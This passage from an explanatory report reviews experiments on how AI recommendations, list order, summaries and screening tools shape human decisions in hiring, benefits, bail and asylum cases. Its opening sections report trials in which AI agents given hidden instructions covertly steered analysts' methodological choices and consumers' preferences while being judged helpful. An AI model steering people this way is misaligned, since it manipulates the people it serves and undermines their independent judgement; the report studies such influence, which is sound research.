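A separate coin flip decided whether the agent advised analysts to expand the service or close it. Analysts recommended expansion 54 per cent of the time when the agent favoured it and 36 per cent of the time when the agent favoured closure. Herdağdelen and colleagues put the effect at about 17 percentage points, with a p-value of 0.069. If the advice had no effect, chance would produce a gap at least this large about 7 times in 100. The result does not meet the usual 5 per cent standard, but each analyst made only one recommendation,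 so the trial could easily have failed to detect a moderate effect.

Before the analysts made their final decision, they had already accepted most of the agent's choices of method, any of which could move the estimate by several percentage points. The 17 points alone therefore don't show that the analysts kept control of the decision that mattered. Suppose yield per hectare shows a gain of 6 per cent and yield per unit of cost shows a gain of 1 per cent. An analyst who has accepted yield per unit of cost as the measure has an estimate well below the board's threshold, so the agent hardly needs to argue for closure.

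Herdağdelen and colleagues tried to predict the recommendations to expand or close from the four earlier coin flips alone, and were right 82 per cent of the time. Always guessing the more common recommendation would have been right 61 per cent of the time, so knowing the coin flips removed more than half of the wrong guesses.

The analysts' own opinions can't explain this, because those opinions didn't affect the coin flips. Luck might explain part of it, because the analysis was exploratory and the four flips had 16 possible combinations, with only about three analysts for each. The 82 per cent figure needs to be replicated with more people, but the basic finding is plausible because it follows from two things the trial measured better or built in: analysts usually accepted the agent's methods, and those methods moved the estimate across the threshold.

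If the researchers had randomised only the final advice, they would have reported an effect of about 17 points and missed most of the agent's influence. In a benefits office, the earlier steps might be choosing which months of income to average and whom to count in the household. If the caseworker accepts the software's proposals on both, the award follows by arithmetic. Measuring the software's whole effect would require varying those proposals as well as its final advice, and seeing how the award changed.

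The trial may understate how far an agent could move the estimate through earlier steps. Each choice had its own coin flip, so the agent's preferences often pushed the estimate in opposite directions. An agent whose preferences all pushed the same way could move it further.

Claude Code also favours some options when it has no hidden instructions. KIberblick reports that an agent with no assigned position picked the same five options in 91 per cent of runs. In ordinary use, then, analysts who always followed it would nearly always reach the same answer. IT之家's *AI悄悄“带偏”专家* (2026) reports the researchers' warning that many teams using one model could produce a false consensus. A board that received matching recommendations from three such teams might mistake them for independent opinions.

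However, the hidden instructions made the agent argue harder than usual. *Everything but the Software* (2026), a case study of software development with AI agents, points out that the trial deliberately strengthened the agent's preferences and covered one task and one model. The 72 points show how far analysts follow an agent that argues for one side. An agent that merely mentioned a preference might have less influence.

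### What the analysts said, and how good their work was

After finishing, the analysts explained why they had chosen each option over the other, without access to their conversations with the agent. Seventy-seven per cent repeated at least one of the agent's arguments, sometimes almost word for word, but only 15 per cent mentioned the agent in any answer. Fifty-two per cent rated the recommendation as more their own than the agent's. Average confidence in the recommendation was 71 out of 100 among analysts who had followed the agent on all four choices and 73 among those who had departed from it at least once.

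Herdağdelen and colleagues found that participants remembered most of their decisions accurately, so 新智元 goes too far in interpreting these answers as a kind of tampering with memory. The questions were also about why an option was better, not who had suggested it. An analyst who found an argument convincing could reasonably repeat it without saying where it came from.

The answers still make it hard to detect influence by reading written reasons. A reviewer would find a sensible case for using yield per hectare and no sign that a different coin flip would probably have led to an equally sensible case for yield per unit of cost. The agent's preference changed the analysis, but the trial can't show whether analysts were persuaded or just went along with the agent to get the job done.

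The analysts who used the agent also seem to have done better work. The researchers recruited 61 analysts, and 11 worked without AI. Six of those 11 made severe errors in method or code, compared with three of the 50 who used the agent. A difference that large is unlikely to be chance, even in such small groups. The median time was 90 minutes without AI and 65 minutes with it. But 新智元 reports that the 11 chose to work without the agent, so they may have differed from the other 50 in skill or effort.

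The quality comparison concerns severe errors, which made an analysis invalid, whereas the 86 per cent concerns four choices in which either option was defensible. An organisation using the agent could therefore get more reliable calculations but lose much of the independent judgement it thought it was getting, and banning the agent might well give the board worse advice.

### Weaker and more selective following

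Other experiments have found people less willing to follow AI, or more willing when the advice suits them. *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making* (Alon-Barkat and Busuioc, 2023) reports three experiments in the Netherlands in which some participants received a prediction from an algorithm and others received an equivalent prediction from a human expert. In the first, with 605 people, participants were no more likely to follow the algorithm than the expert.

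The second experiment, with 904 people, gave the same result, but participants also showed *selective adherence*, meaning that they followed advice more readily when it matched a stereotype about a group, whether the advice came from the algorithm or the expert. In the third experiment, 1,345 civil servants showed neither extra trust in the algorithm nor selective adherence. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc suggest that a recent scandal had made the civil servants more alert to discrimination. Dutch authorities, relying partly on an algorithm, had wrongly accused thousands of parents of childcare benefit fraud.

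The AI's recommendations could still have a large effect on decisions, because these experiments compared them with a human expert's recommendations. If people followed both sources 80 per cent of the time, the experiments would find no special trust in the algorithm, even though its advice was changing many decisions. The results are evidence against the idea that people follow AI because they think its judgement is better than a human expert's.

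Wilson and colleagues' main results show little sign of selective adherence. For high-status jobs, an AI that favoured white candidates moved selections about as far from the no-AI rate as one that favoured the other candidates. For low-status jobs, the AI moved selections by 43 points when it went against the stereotype and by 28 when it matched the stereotype, although the no-AI rate for these jobs may be unreliable.

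A large European experiment found that professionals followed biased advice but did not give up their own preferences. In *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues recruited 1,411 people who worked in human resources or banking in Italy and Germany. Each made 12 choices between two applicants for a job or a loan. The applicants were real people who had earlier done timed arithmetic and played a game in which they decided how much borrowed money to repay. The professionals' pay depended on how one of their chosen applicants had performed.

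About a third of the professionals decided alone. Another third had help from a "generic" AI that took account of gender and nationality and strongly favoured men. The rest used a "fair" AI that left out both. The researchers told participants which kind of AI they had and showed them which characteristics it favoured.

Participants were as likely to follow the generic AI as the fair one, and their oversight did not prevent the generic AI's discrimination. The fair AI reduced gender bias but not nationality bias, as Germans and Italians each tended to prefer candidates of their own nationality. Participants' own preferences influenced their decisions as much with an AI as without one.

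The experiment can't give a recommendation effect comparable to the 81 points, because each AI's advice depended on the applicants. It randomised which system people used, which is closer to the choice an employer faces when buying one. The persistent nationality bias shows that people can generally follow an AI and still override it where they have a strong preference. In interviews afterwards, participants asked for clearer guidance on when to override, so they may sometimes have followed the AI because they didn't know what their employer would want.

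Expertise may help people resist advice, but the evidence is mixed. In *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work* (2026), 20 professionals thought aloud while using an AI agent on a data-science hiring test. Those who delegated more finished more of the test but were more likely to produce invalid solutions. Experts more often slowed down to check the agent's work. IT之家 reports that neither experience nor self-rated expertise reliably reduced the agent's influence in Anthropic's trial. The results may differ because checking can reveal an invalid solution, whereas both options in Anthropic's trial would pass a check.

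### Near-ties and clear cases

Wilson and colleagues chose résumés of similar quality, and Herdağdelen and colleagues chose questions with two defensible answers. This makes the experiments fair and easy to interpret, but it also means that they tested people where advice should matter most. Suppose a recruiter scores applicants out of 100, and an AI recommendation is worth 10 points to her. It will reverse her choice between applicants she would score at 70 and 66, but not between applicants she would score at 90 and 50. In general, if *m* is the gap between the two options in her own judgement and *k* is the weight she gives the advice, the advice can change her choice only if:

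|*m*| < *k*

The experiments kept *m* close to zero, so even a small *k* would have produced a large effect. They therefore do not measure the average effect across an ordinary set of applications or claims. If a fifth of an office's cases are near-ties with an effect of 81 points, and the rest are clearer cases with an effect of 10 points, the average effect is about 24 points.

Neither experiment provides much evidence about clear cases. Wilson and colleagues included an unsuitable candidate in every round, but the simulated AI never recommended him, so the experiment could not show how many people would follow plainly bad advice. Herdağdelen and colleagues tested whether the agent's advice led analysts to make a recommendation that contradicted their own estimate. The effect was 23 points, but it is too uncertain to answer the question (p = 0.11).

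Experiments suggest that AI advice still influences people when one option is better than another. Nonalgorithmic's *The AI steered them wrong and they still called it helpful* (2026) describes a study by Sabour, Liu and colleagues in which 233 people considered everyday decisions, such as which fitness tracker to buy. Each decision had four options, one of which the researchers designed to be the best. AI advisers with hidden instructions to promote a worse option shifted preferences towards it by up to 38 points in financial decisions and 20 points in emotional ones. More than three-quarters of participants still called these advisers helpful.

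The 38-point shift is the largest the study found, and its advisers argued their case in conversation, so the figure can't be taken as a typical rate for a screening tool. Participants may also not have recognised the best option as the best. The value of *m* depends on how clear the case looks to the person deciding, and a question with a definite answer is a near-tie for anyone who doesn't know the answer.

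Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people’s willingness to say “I don’t know”*, asked 3,132 people difficult questions for which the AI's advice was always wrong. Participants could decline to answer, but those with access to the AI almost never did. They were right about a third as often as people without it, yet nearly twice as confident. When the researchers rewarded right answers and penalised wrong ones, people followed the advice less and answered more accurately. The fixed payment in the résumé experiment may therefore have increased the effect of the AI's recommendation.

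The near-tie results may still be realistic for an important part of screening, the decisions people make after the clear cases have been filtered out. A filter that works well removes the clearly unsuitable applicants, so those left on the shortlist tend to be close in quality. Similarly, a benefits agency that pays straightforward claims automatically leaves its caseworkers with the doubtful ones. In both settings, near-ties make up a much larger share of the cases the formal decider sees than of all cases, so any recommendation that comes with them could have an effect closer to the laboratory figures.

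An experiment could measure how the effect of an AI's recommendation depends on how clearly one applicant is better than the other. Recruiters would first score a set of applicants without AI. The researcher would then show other recruiters pairs of applicants whose average scores differ by 0, 10, 20 or 40 points, and flip a coin to decide which applicant the AI recommends. An employer could combine the results with the score gaps in its own applicant pool to estimate the effect on its hires. The pairs with the widest gaps would require the fewest recruiters, since even a handful choosing the weaker applicant would be informative.

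## Experiments that change only the order or the summary

Some AI screening stages only sort cases or shorten files. They give the formal decider no recommendation to accept or reject, so an override rate can't measure their influence. Researchers can still use the method of the recommendation experiments, keeping the case the same and randomly varying what the AI stage does with it.

### The same applicant in two places

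People choose an item more often when it is near the top of a list than when the same item is further down, an effect called *position bias*. An employer can't measure this bias from ordinary hiring records, because a working ranking puts stronger applicants at the top, and they would be chosen more often anyway. To separate the effect of position from that of quality, the employer has to show the same applicant at two different positions in the list.

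Suppose recruiters interview 60 per cent of the applicants whom the software ranks first and 20 per cent of those it ranks tenth. For a random half of its vacancies, the employer swaps the two applicants before the recruiter opens the list, with these results:

| | Interviewed when shown first | Interviewed when shown tenth |
|---|---|---|
| Applicant the software ranked first | 60% | 30% |
| Applicant the software ranked tenth | 40% | 20% |

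Moving from tenth place to first adds 30 points to the stronger applicant's chance and 20 points to the weaker one's, an average of 25. Quality, meaning anything in the file that appeals to recruiters, adds 20 points in first place and 10 in tenth, an average of 15. The averages add up to the original gap of 40 points, so position accounts for 62.5 per cent of it and quality for 37.5 per cent. This averaging is the Shapley rule again. Other ways of dividing the gap would give position between 50 and 75 per cent.

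*Unbiased Learning-to-Rank with Biased Feedback* (2016) describes the swap test for search engines, using a simple model:

chance of a click = chance of looking at that position × chance of clicking on a result once seen

A swap changes only the first factor. In the hiring example, both applicants do twice as well in first place as in tenth, so under this model recruiters look at first place twice as often. The employer can work this out without knowing which applicant is better. The model is too simple if recruiters also treat a high position as a sign of quality (trust bias). The swap would still measure the total effect of position, but it couldn't separate the effect of trust from the effect of files going unread.

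Swapping neighbouring applicants can measure the effect of position with less harm than moving the best applicant to tenth place. *Estimating Position Bias without Intrusive Interventions* (2018) notes that swaps can be used to compare any two positions. The employer can compare each place with the next, then multiply the results down the list. If each place gets about 7 per cent fewer looks than the one above it, tenth place gets about half as many as first (0.926⁹ ≈ 0.5). But a 7 per cent difference is much harder to detect than a twofold one, so the employer would need many more vacancies.

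Shuffling the whole list tests every position at once. The travel site Expedia did this for some hotel searches, and *The Power of Rankings* uses the data to show that position affected which hotels people looked at, but not which of those they booked. It values the average effect of position at $1.92, less than earlier estimates made without randomised rankings. If recruiters behave similarly, the order affects whose files they open, but they use their own judgement to choose among those candidates.

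Order can matter even when a reviewer reads everything. In an experiment by the Behavioural Insights Team, a British research organisation, candidates did better if a reviewer saw them first or straight after a poor candidate. A list sorted from best to worst gives the top candidate the advantage of being seen first and puts everyone else after someone stronger. To counter these effects, the team gave each reviewer the answers in a different random order.

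### Hiring from a ranked list

In *Does Fair Ranking Improve Minority Outcomes?*, Sühr, Hilgard and Lakkaraju (2020) asked 1,079 people online to act as employers. For each of three jobs, participants saw ten candidates on one page, seven men and three women, and picked four in order of preference. The candidates came from TaskRabbit, a site for hiring people to do odd jobs.

Some participants saw TaskRabbit's own order, in which most of the women were in the bottom half. Others saw a random order, and a third group saw a "fair" order that put the women in second, fourth and sixth place. The candidates and their details were the same in all three orders, so only the order could cause a difference beyond chance. The table gives the percentage of choices that went to women.

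| Job and choice | TaskRabbit order | Random order | Fair order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moving help, first choice | 10.3 | 22.0 | 27.7 |
| Moving help, all four choices | 23.3 | 27.3 | 28.5 |
| Event staffing, first choice | 15.6 | 22.3 | 28.7 |
| Event staffing, all four choices | 29.9 | 30.5 | 32.4 |
| Shopping, first choice | 20.7 | 24.5 | 27.8 |
| Shopping, all four choices | 28.5 | 31.3 | 32.9 |

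For moving help, replacing TaskRabbit's order with the fair one raised women's share of first choices by 17 points but their share of all four choices by only 5. The order mattered much more for an employer with one vacancy than for one drawing up a shortlist of four. Both figures are minimums for the share of choices that the order changed, because they miss cases where the new order led someone to choose a different man. The flip share for first choices was therefore at least 17 per cent.

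Position mattered less when the candidates differed more in quality. In one set, the men and women had almost equally little experience, and the fair order raised women's share of the four moving-help choices from 12 to 22 per cent. In another, the men had generally completed far more jobs, and the share rose only from 17 to 18 per cent. About 60 people contributed to each figure, so the exact sizes are uncertain, but the pattern matches the earlier point about near-ties. When Sühr and colleagues swapped the genders, so that each list had three men, the fair order helped the men too.

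The researchers chose lists with women near the bottom because otherwise a fair ranking would have changed little. They also told participants that an algorithm had ranked the candidates using full résumés, which participants couldn't see, so following the order was partly a sensible use of information.

Fabris, Rus and colleagues (2025), in *Does fair ranking lead to fair recruitment outcomes?*, tested whether position bias depends on believing that an AI selected the candidates. Their 142 participants shortlisted one or three candidates from lists of 10 or 20 for ten jobs. Half read that an AI had selected the candidates, while the others read nothing about how the list was made. The first group took 24 per cent of their choices from the bottom half of the list and the second took 25 per cent, a difference well within chance. An office therefore can't assume that training staff to be sceptical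 of AI will remove position bias.

Participants chose from the bottom half of the list 31 per cent of the time when candidates for a job were similar and 18 per cent when they varied more. If neither order nor quality mattered, the figure would be 50 per cent. Fabris and colleagues interpret the lower figure as stronger position bias, but most lists put better candidates higher, so part of the difference may come from participants correctly passing over weaker candidates. Their comparison of interfaces avoids this problem. When participants had to click to see a candidate's full details, choices from the bottom half fell from 27 to 22 per cent.

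The researchers also changed the order of the same candidates. One ranking favoured people with European names, and the reverse ranking favoured people with non-European names. Under the first, non-European candidates were on average 22 per cent less likely than Europeans to make the shortlist. Under the second, the two groups did about equally well. Reversing the order made non-European candidates as visible as Europeans had been, but it only removed the Europeans' advantage. An employer therefore can't use an audit of how high each group appears to predict whom recruiters will choose.

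Neither experiment involved real jobs. In 2019, Ecuador's government ran a test with much higher stakes when it changed the order of vacancies on the website where teachers apply for permanent posts. In *Order Effects and Employment Decisions*, Ajzenman, Elacqua and colleagues (2021) compared 18,133 teachers. Half saw hard-to-staff schools first, and the rest saw an alphabetical list. Both groups had the same information, a week to apply and four more days to change their minds.

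Listing these schools first raised the share of teachers who made one their first choice from 40 to 45 per cent. The share of teachers the system assigned to one rose from 27 to 30 per cent. The effect was larger for teachers with more vacancies to choose from, but not for those who did worse on a test of attention. Ajzenman and colleagues suggest that many teachers stopped looking once they found schools that seemed good enough.

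The 5-point effect is far smaller than the 17 points for moving help, although the two aren't directly comparable. An alphabetical list already has some hard-to-staff schools near the top, so the government's change moved those schools less far than swapping the top and bottom of the list would have. Even so, the order determined where several hundred people were assigned to work, although no school was recommended to them.

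### How a queue decides by delay

A moderator who works through a queue may make the same decision on a post wherever it is in the queue, but its position determines when she makes it. Suppose the platform's moderators check 4,000 reports a day at a steady rate, and the number of people who have yet to see a threatening post halves every six hours. At position 500, a moderator removes the post after three hours and prevents 71 per cent of the views it would have had after the report. At position 4,000, she removes it after 24 hours and prevents 6 per cent, although the log records the same removal.

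At position 4,001, the post waits until the next day, when 20,000 new reports arrive. If the software rates at least 4,000 of these as more severe, the post waits again, and it may never reach a moderator. Delay can also settle the outcome in a benefits office, where a caseworker may approve an emergency rent payment after the landlord has evicted the claimant. To capture this influence, an investigator has to measure what happened by a certain date, as well as what the person decided.

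In *AI-based chest X-ray prioritization in the lung cancer diagnostic pathway*, Woznitza, Smith and colleagues (2026) ran a trial on 93,326 chest X-rays in five groups of English hospitals. AI software marked possible abnormalities on every X-ray, and staff could always see the marks. On randomly chosen days, the software also alerted staff to suspicious X-rays so that they could report on those first. The trial therefore tested the effect of prioritization separately from the effect of having AI.

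| Median time from X-ray to | Without AI priority | With AI priority |
|---|---|---|
| Written report | 47 hours | 34 hours |
| CT scan | 53 days | 53 days |
| Lung cancer diagnosis | 46 days | 44 days |

Only the time to a report clearly changed. The results are compatible with a time to diagnosis anywhere from 17 per cent shorter to 16 per cent longer. Woznitza and colleagues think the hospitals had too little capacity to report immediately and arrange the next tests. In an earlier study by members of the same team, staff reported on X-rays immediately and sent patients for a same-day CT scan if needed, which cut the median time to diagnosis from 63 days to 32.

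Other research on radiology queues often doesn't measure what happens after the report. *Evolving and Novel Applications of Artificial Intelligence in Thoracic Imaging*, a review, describes an algorithm that cut the time to a report for critical cases from about 56 minutes to 11. That shows the new order changed when radiologists reported on these cases, but not that patients got treatment sooner.

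When prioritised and ordinary cases in a queue experiment share the same staff, moving one group forward pushes the other back, so the gap between them overstates the gain from prioritising. This problem also affects moderation and may account for some of the 13 hours saved on reports. A platform could avoid it by giving each team its own queue and randomly choosing which teams use the AI order.

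The X-ray result doesn't carry over to a queue that staff never finish, because the hospitals reported on nearly every X-ray under either arrangement.

### What a summary can change

An AI summary can influence a caseworker through omission, emphasis and wording. It can leave out the hospital stay that made a claimant miss an appointment, mention it only in the last line after a long paragraph about missed appointments, or write that the claimant "failed to attend" when the file says "could not attend". *Quantifying Cognitive Bias Induction in LLM-Generated Content* (2025) notes that a language model may also add information that wasn't in the source.

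A summary-swap test measures a summary's influence by giving caseworkers different summaries of the same file at random, while another group reads the whole file. Suppose 55 per cent of caseworkers stop the payment after reading a summary that omits the hospital, 35 per cent after reading one that includes it, and 30 per cent after reading the whole file. Omitting the hospital raises the rate by 20 points, and reading the better summary instead of the file raises it by 5, perhaps because the file contains a sympathetic doctor's letter that neither summary mentions.

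To find how much summaries matter across an office, an investigator needs two numbers:

share of decisions changed = share of files whose summary has a relevant fault × chance that the fault changes the decision

If 5 per cent of summaries leave out something like a hospital stay, and the omission changes the decision in 20 per cent of those cases, then omissions change 1 per cent of all decisions. Most studies measure either how often summaries omit something or how often an omission changes the decision, but not both.

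### Studies that compare summaries

Rickman (2025), in *Evaluating gender bias in large language models in long-term care*, made male and female versions of the care records of 617 older people from a London local authority and had language models summarise both versions. The facts were otherwise identical, so a consistent difference between the summaries had to come from how the model treated gender.

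Google's Gemma produced the largest differences. Its summaries of the male versions focused more on physical and mental health and used more direct language, while its summaries of the female versions more often played down the person's needs. *Sex and gender in digital mental health* gives an example in which the male summary kept objective language about cognitive decline and fracture risk, while the female summary recast these as emotional sensitivity and anxiety. Meta's Llama 3 showed no gender differences on any of Rickman's measures. Both models date from 2024, so the results are of little help in choosing a current model to buy, but a council could run the same test on any model.

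A social worker might arrange less help for a woman if the summary describes her as anxious when her file records that she is likely to break a bone, though a social worker who has visited her at home may already know about the risk. Rickman measured the wording but not the help people received, so the second number in the formula is missing. The test also can't detect faults that affect men and women equally, such as a model leaving every hospital stay out of every summary.

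Pastorino and Moosavi (2025), in *Frame In, Frame Out*, measured a broader kind of slant in news summaries from 27 models. They looked at *framing*, or shaping how readers interpret events through selective emphasis and omission. The models' summaries often contained more framing than human-written ones, particularly on science and public health. The human baseline is useful because any summary leaves things out, and an office without AI might have a junior colleague write it. But again the study compared texts, and nobody made a decision after reading them.

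### Studies that measure the effect on readers

In *First Impressions*, Wang, Goyal and colleagues (2026) report a randomised experiment with 278 people. They varied whether AI summaries of Amazon product reviews were positive or negative and whether the summaries came before or after the customers' own reviews. The summaries changed what people thought of the products, and negative summaries had a larger effect than positive ones. Participants said they preferred the customers' reviews, and they often underestimated how much the summaries had influenced them.

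*AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes* (2025) reports a larger experiment in which a summary, placed above or among the search results, emphasised either harms or health benefits. Readers found the summaries about harms more useful but trusted both kinds about equally. An organisation that monitored only how much its staff trusted a summary tool could therefore miss that the summaries had become one-sided.

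Both experiments measured opinions and impressions, not purchases or official decisions. Unlike a shopper, who can freely change her mind about a kettle, a caseworker has rules to apply and may have to defend her decision. The experiments also don't show how often ordinary AI summaries are slanted enough to matter. Multiplying their effects by the differences Rickman found would mix results about products such as kettles with results about care records, so the two kinds of study can't yet provide a figure for any real office.

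### Summaries of asylum interviews

The Home Office's *Evaluation of AI trials in the asylum decision making process* (2025) comes closer, because it covers officials deciding real claims. In 2024 the department tested a language model that summarises asylum interview transcripts, which can exceed 50 pages. Staff in two offices logged 334 cases with the tool and 95 without it.

The tool cut the time spent reviewing transcripts by an average of 23 minutes per case, or 32 per cent, which implies a fall from about 72 minutes to 49. Staff reported their own times, and the department chose the offices because they were available. Some of the saving may come from officials remembering a case faster when they return to it. But if they also read less of the transcript, they are less likely to notice what the summary left out.

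Specialists checked every summary before officials saw it and found that 9 per cent were inaccurate or missing information. They removed these summaries, and officials handled the cases in the usual way. The pilot therefore measured how often the model made mistakes but kept them from affecting anyone. In ordinary use, checking every summary against its transcript would take up much of the time the tool is supposed to save.

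The evaluation found no sign that the tool affected the quality of decisions. Reviewers examined a sample and upheld a similar proportion in both groups. This is reassuring about serious mistakes, but either granting or refusing asylum might be defensible in a close case, and reviewers could uphold both answers. The evaluation also found no significant difference in outcomes for the most common nationality, but reports that the pilot was too small to test for differences across all groups.

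The comparison was also too small to rule out a substantial overall effect. If about half of claims normally succeed, chance could produce a gap of up to 11 percentage points between groups of 334 and 95 cases. A tool that turned one grant in ten into a refusal would lower the success rate by 5 points, which a comparison of this size would probably not detect.

None of the officials the evaluators interviewed felt the summaries had influenced their decisions. Their answers are weak evidence, because participants in Wang and colleagues' experiment underestimated the influence of summaries. In April 2026 the minister Alex Norris told Parliament that officials cannot use the tool to decide a claim, according to Parallel Parliament's *Asylum* (2026). His statement doesn't address what an official knows about the claim when she decides it. According to a legal opinion covered by EIN, an immigration-law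 information service, the tool gives the official new text to consider instead of just indexing the original.

The 9 per cent of summaries that the specialists removed would suit a summary-swap test. The Home Office could give officials transcripts from closed cases, some with the faulty summary, some with a corrected one and some with none, and ask for a decision on each. The difference between the first two groups would show how often a faulty summary changes the decision, even when the official has the full transcript.

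## Field trials that add or remove the AI stage

Swapping a recommendation, a position or a summary shows how much the content of an AI output matters. An organisation deciding whether to use a tool at all needs a broader comparison, between its decisions with the tool and its decisions without it. A field trial makes this comparison on real cases. Researchers randomly choose which cases go through the AI stage and then compare the results:

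total effect = outcome rate with the AI stage − outcome rate without it

Suppose a benefits agency flips a coin for each claim to decide whether the caseworker sees a fraud score. Caseworkers stop the payment on 44 per cent of claims with a score and 40 per cent of claims without one, so the total effect of showing the score is 4 percentage points. Some caseworkers may have followed the score. Others may have made their own judgment but read the file more carefully when the score was high, or skimmed it when the score was low. The total effect combines all of these responses, so it is the figure the agency needs when deciding whether to keep the score, but it doesn't show which responses mattered.

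### A risk assessment for a judge

The best worked-out example comes from Dane County, Wisconsin, where a judge decides soon after an arrest how to release the person before trial. The options are a signature bond, which requires no deposit, and cash bail, which requires the person to deposit a set amount of money. The Public Safety Assessment (PSA) uses age and criminal history to score the risk that someone will miss a court date, commit a new crime or commit a new violent crime. A fixed formula then turns the scores into a recommendation of signature bond or cash bail.

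Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024), in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, analysed 1,891 first arrests. The judge received the PSA in a random half of them. The researchers also knew what it recommended in the other half, so they could sort all the cases by recommendation. Their counts give these rates of cash bail:

| PSA recommendation | Judge did not see the PSA | Judge saw the PSA |
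|---|---|---|
| Signature bond | 14.9% | 11.4% |
| Cash bail | 43.3% | 51.6% |
| All cases | 25.2% | 25.6% |

The first two rows show that the judge moved towards the PSA's recommendation in both directions. These movements cancelled out, so the bottom row shows almost no difference. Applying the limits on the flip share to each recommendation separately shows that the PSA changed between about 5 and 51 per cent of decisions. Using only the overall rates would have given a lower limit of 0.4 per cent.

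The judge agreed with the PSA in 75.5 per cent of cases where it was available, but also in 69.9 per cent of cases where the judge did not see it. The PSA therefore raised agreement by 5.6 points, with a margin of error of about 4 points.

### Judging decisions when some outcomes never happen

It is harder to find out whether the PSA improved the judge's decisions. Ben-Michael and colleagues count two kinds of mistake. The judge can give a signature bond to someone who then misses court or commits a crime, or impose cash bail on someone who would have done neither with a signature bond. Researchers can find the first kind in court records but not the second, because nobody sees how a person given cash bail would have behaved otherwise.

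Random assignment gets around this. Suppose each half of the trial has 1,000 people, 800 of whom would cause no trouble with a signature bond. The researchers don't know this number, but chance makes it about the same in both halves. Without the PSA, the judge gives signature bonds to 600 of these 800 people, so 200 get unnecessary cash bail. With the PSA, 620 get signature bonds and 180 get unnecessary cash bail. The researchers can observe the 600 and the 620, and the difference is 20 whatever the true total is, so they can measure the change in mistakes without knowing how many there were.

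The calculation depends on the PSA affecting people only through the judge's decision. The trial was therefore *single-blind*, meaning the arrested person did not know whether the judge had a recommendation. If a judge told a man that the PSA rated him likely to miss court, he might take more care to turn up, and his behaviour could not then be compared with that of people whose judges had no recommendation.

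The researchers also compared the judge with the PSA acting alone, although no court let the PSA decide a case. Where the judge and the PSA agree, they are right or wrong together, so those cases don't affect the comparison. Where the PSA recommended cash bail and the judge gave a signature bond, the person's later behaviour shows which of them was right. This is unknown only where the judge imposed cash bail against the PSA's recommendation, which happened in about 9 per cent of the cases the judge decided without the PSA. The researchers can still calculate the highest and lowest possible differences between the two error rates by assuming first that all of these people would have caused trouble if given a signature bond, and then that none would.

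The PSA did not significantly change the judge's error rate for missed court dates, new crimes or new violent crimes. Following the PSA alone would have led to more unnecessary cash bail than the judge imposed. Whether that makes the PSA worse than the judge depends on how bad each kind of mistake is. For missed court dates, the data clearly favour the judge only if an unnecessary cash bail is at least 1.63 times as bad as a signature bond for someone who then fails to appear. Below that ratio, the data do not clearly favour either the judge or the PSA.

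These interim results cover about 40 per cent of the trial's cases and a single judge. A judge who trusted the PSA more might have followed it far more often.

### Résumés that a machine selected

Filters need a different kind of trial because the people they reject are normally not evaluated further. Cowgill (2020), in *Bias and Productivity in Humans and Algorithms*, studied a large company that was hiring software engineers. The company trained an algorithm on past applicants to predict who would pass its interviews. Experienced staff had been reading résumés to choose whom to interview, and during the trial the algorithm overrode a random subset of their choices.

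The trial changed only this first step. Employees still interviewed the candidates face to face, and the interviews determined who got an offer. The interviewers did not know whether a person or the algorithm had picked each candidate, so they could not defer to the algorithm or hold its choice against anyone. The algorithm therefore influenced offers only by changing who was interviewed.

Candidates whom the algorithm picked but human screeners would have rejected were 14 per cent more likely to pass the interview and get an offer than candidates whom both picked. They were also 18 per cent more likely to accept.

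The test behind the 14 per cent figure slightly favours the algorithm, since the company had built it to predict who would pass these interviews. It could have done well by learning the interviewers' tastes, even if those tastes were not sensible. But the people hired this way were also more productive in the job, which is harder to explain by those tastes alone.

When Cowgill told the human screeners the algorithm's results, they deferred to them. The company might therefore have ended up with much the same shortlist if it had left the screeners formally in charge and shown them those results.

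Cowgill's results also show that a filter's code can be a misleading guide to its effects, because the algorithm's weights often pointed in the opposite direction from its effect on a group. For example, an algorithm can give inexperienced applicants a lower score and still help them if the human screeners it replaces marked them down even more. The company's algorithm led to more interviews for people with no previous experience, people without a referral and graduates of less prestigious colleges. At an employer whose screeners already welcomed such applicants, the same algorithm could have reduced their chances.

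### An AI interviewer and a human decision

*Voice AI in Firms* (Jabarian and Henkel, 2025) describes a much larger trial, in which the AI interviewed applicants but did not select or recommend any. The trial was run with PSG Global Solutions, a recruitment company that hires customer service staff in the Philippines, and randomised 67,056 applications. An AI voice agent interviewed 40,103 of the applicants, human recruiters interviewed 13,557, and the remaining 13,396 could choose between the two. In every group, a human recruiter reviewed the interview and standardised test results, then decided whether to make an offer.

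| Share of all applicants who | Human interviewer | AI interviewer |
|---|---|---|
| Received an offer | 8.70% | 9.73% |
| Started the job | 5.63% | 6.62% |
| Were still employed after a month | 4.62% | 5.42% |

The AI interviews raised the number of offers by 12 per cent, or about one extra offer for every 100 applicants. Jabarian and Henkel's revised *Voice AI in Firms* (2026) adds that the workers hired after AI interviews were no less productive. Only 15 per cent of the company's surveyed recruiters expected AI interviews to lead to more offers, while 36 per cent expected fewer.

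One explanation for the extra offers is that the AI collected better information. Half of its interviews covered at least ten of the 14 possible topics, compared with a quarter of the human ones. But human recruiters also ended about 25 per cent of their interviews early because the applicant did not meet some requirement, such as living close enough to the job, while the AI did this in about 7 per cent. Ending an interview is also a decision, so some of the extra offers may have gone to people whom a human recruiter would have cut off.

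Recruiters also gave the interview score less weight when an AI had conducted the interview. Among applicants who came to the company's offices, a one-standard-deviation rise in the score went with a rise of 10 percentage points in the chance of an offer after a human interview, but only 7 after an AI one. Recruiters relied somewhat more on the language test after AI interviews. They knew which applicants the AI had interviewed, so they may have trusted a conversation less when they had not taken part in it. eWeek's *AI-interviewed Applicants are 12% More Likely to Get an Offer* reported that recruiters took about twice as long to review the AI interviews, although they did not have to conduct them.

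Recruiters who interviewed an applicant also made the decision about that applicant. Switching to AI interviews therefore changed both who asked the questions and whether the interviewer made the decision. Adding a group in which one recruiter decided based on another recruiter's interview would show how much of the 12 per cent comes from the AI and how much from having someone other than the interviewer decide.

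The average also doesn't show how the effect differed between applicants. The two offer rates alone are consistent with the choice of interviewer having changed the result for anywhere between 1 and 18 per cent of them. Some applicants probably lost an offer because of the AI, since it broke down in 7 per cent of its interviews and the applicant refused to continue in another 5 per cent. Among 61 recruiters with enough cases to compare, 69 per cent made offers more often after AI interviews and 31 per cent less often, though some of that variation is due to chance.

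### Letting applicants choose the interviewer

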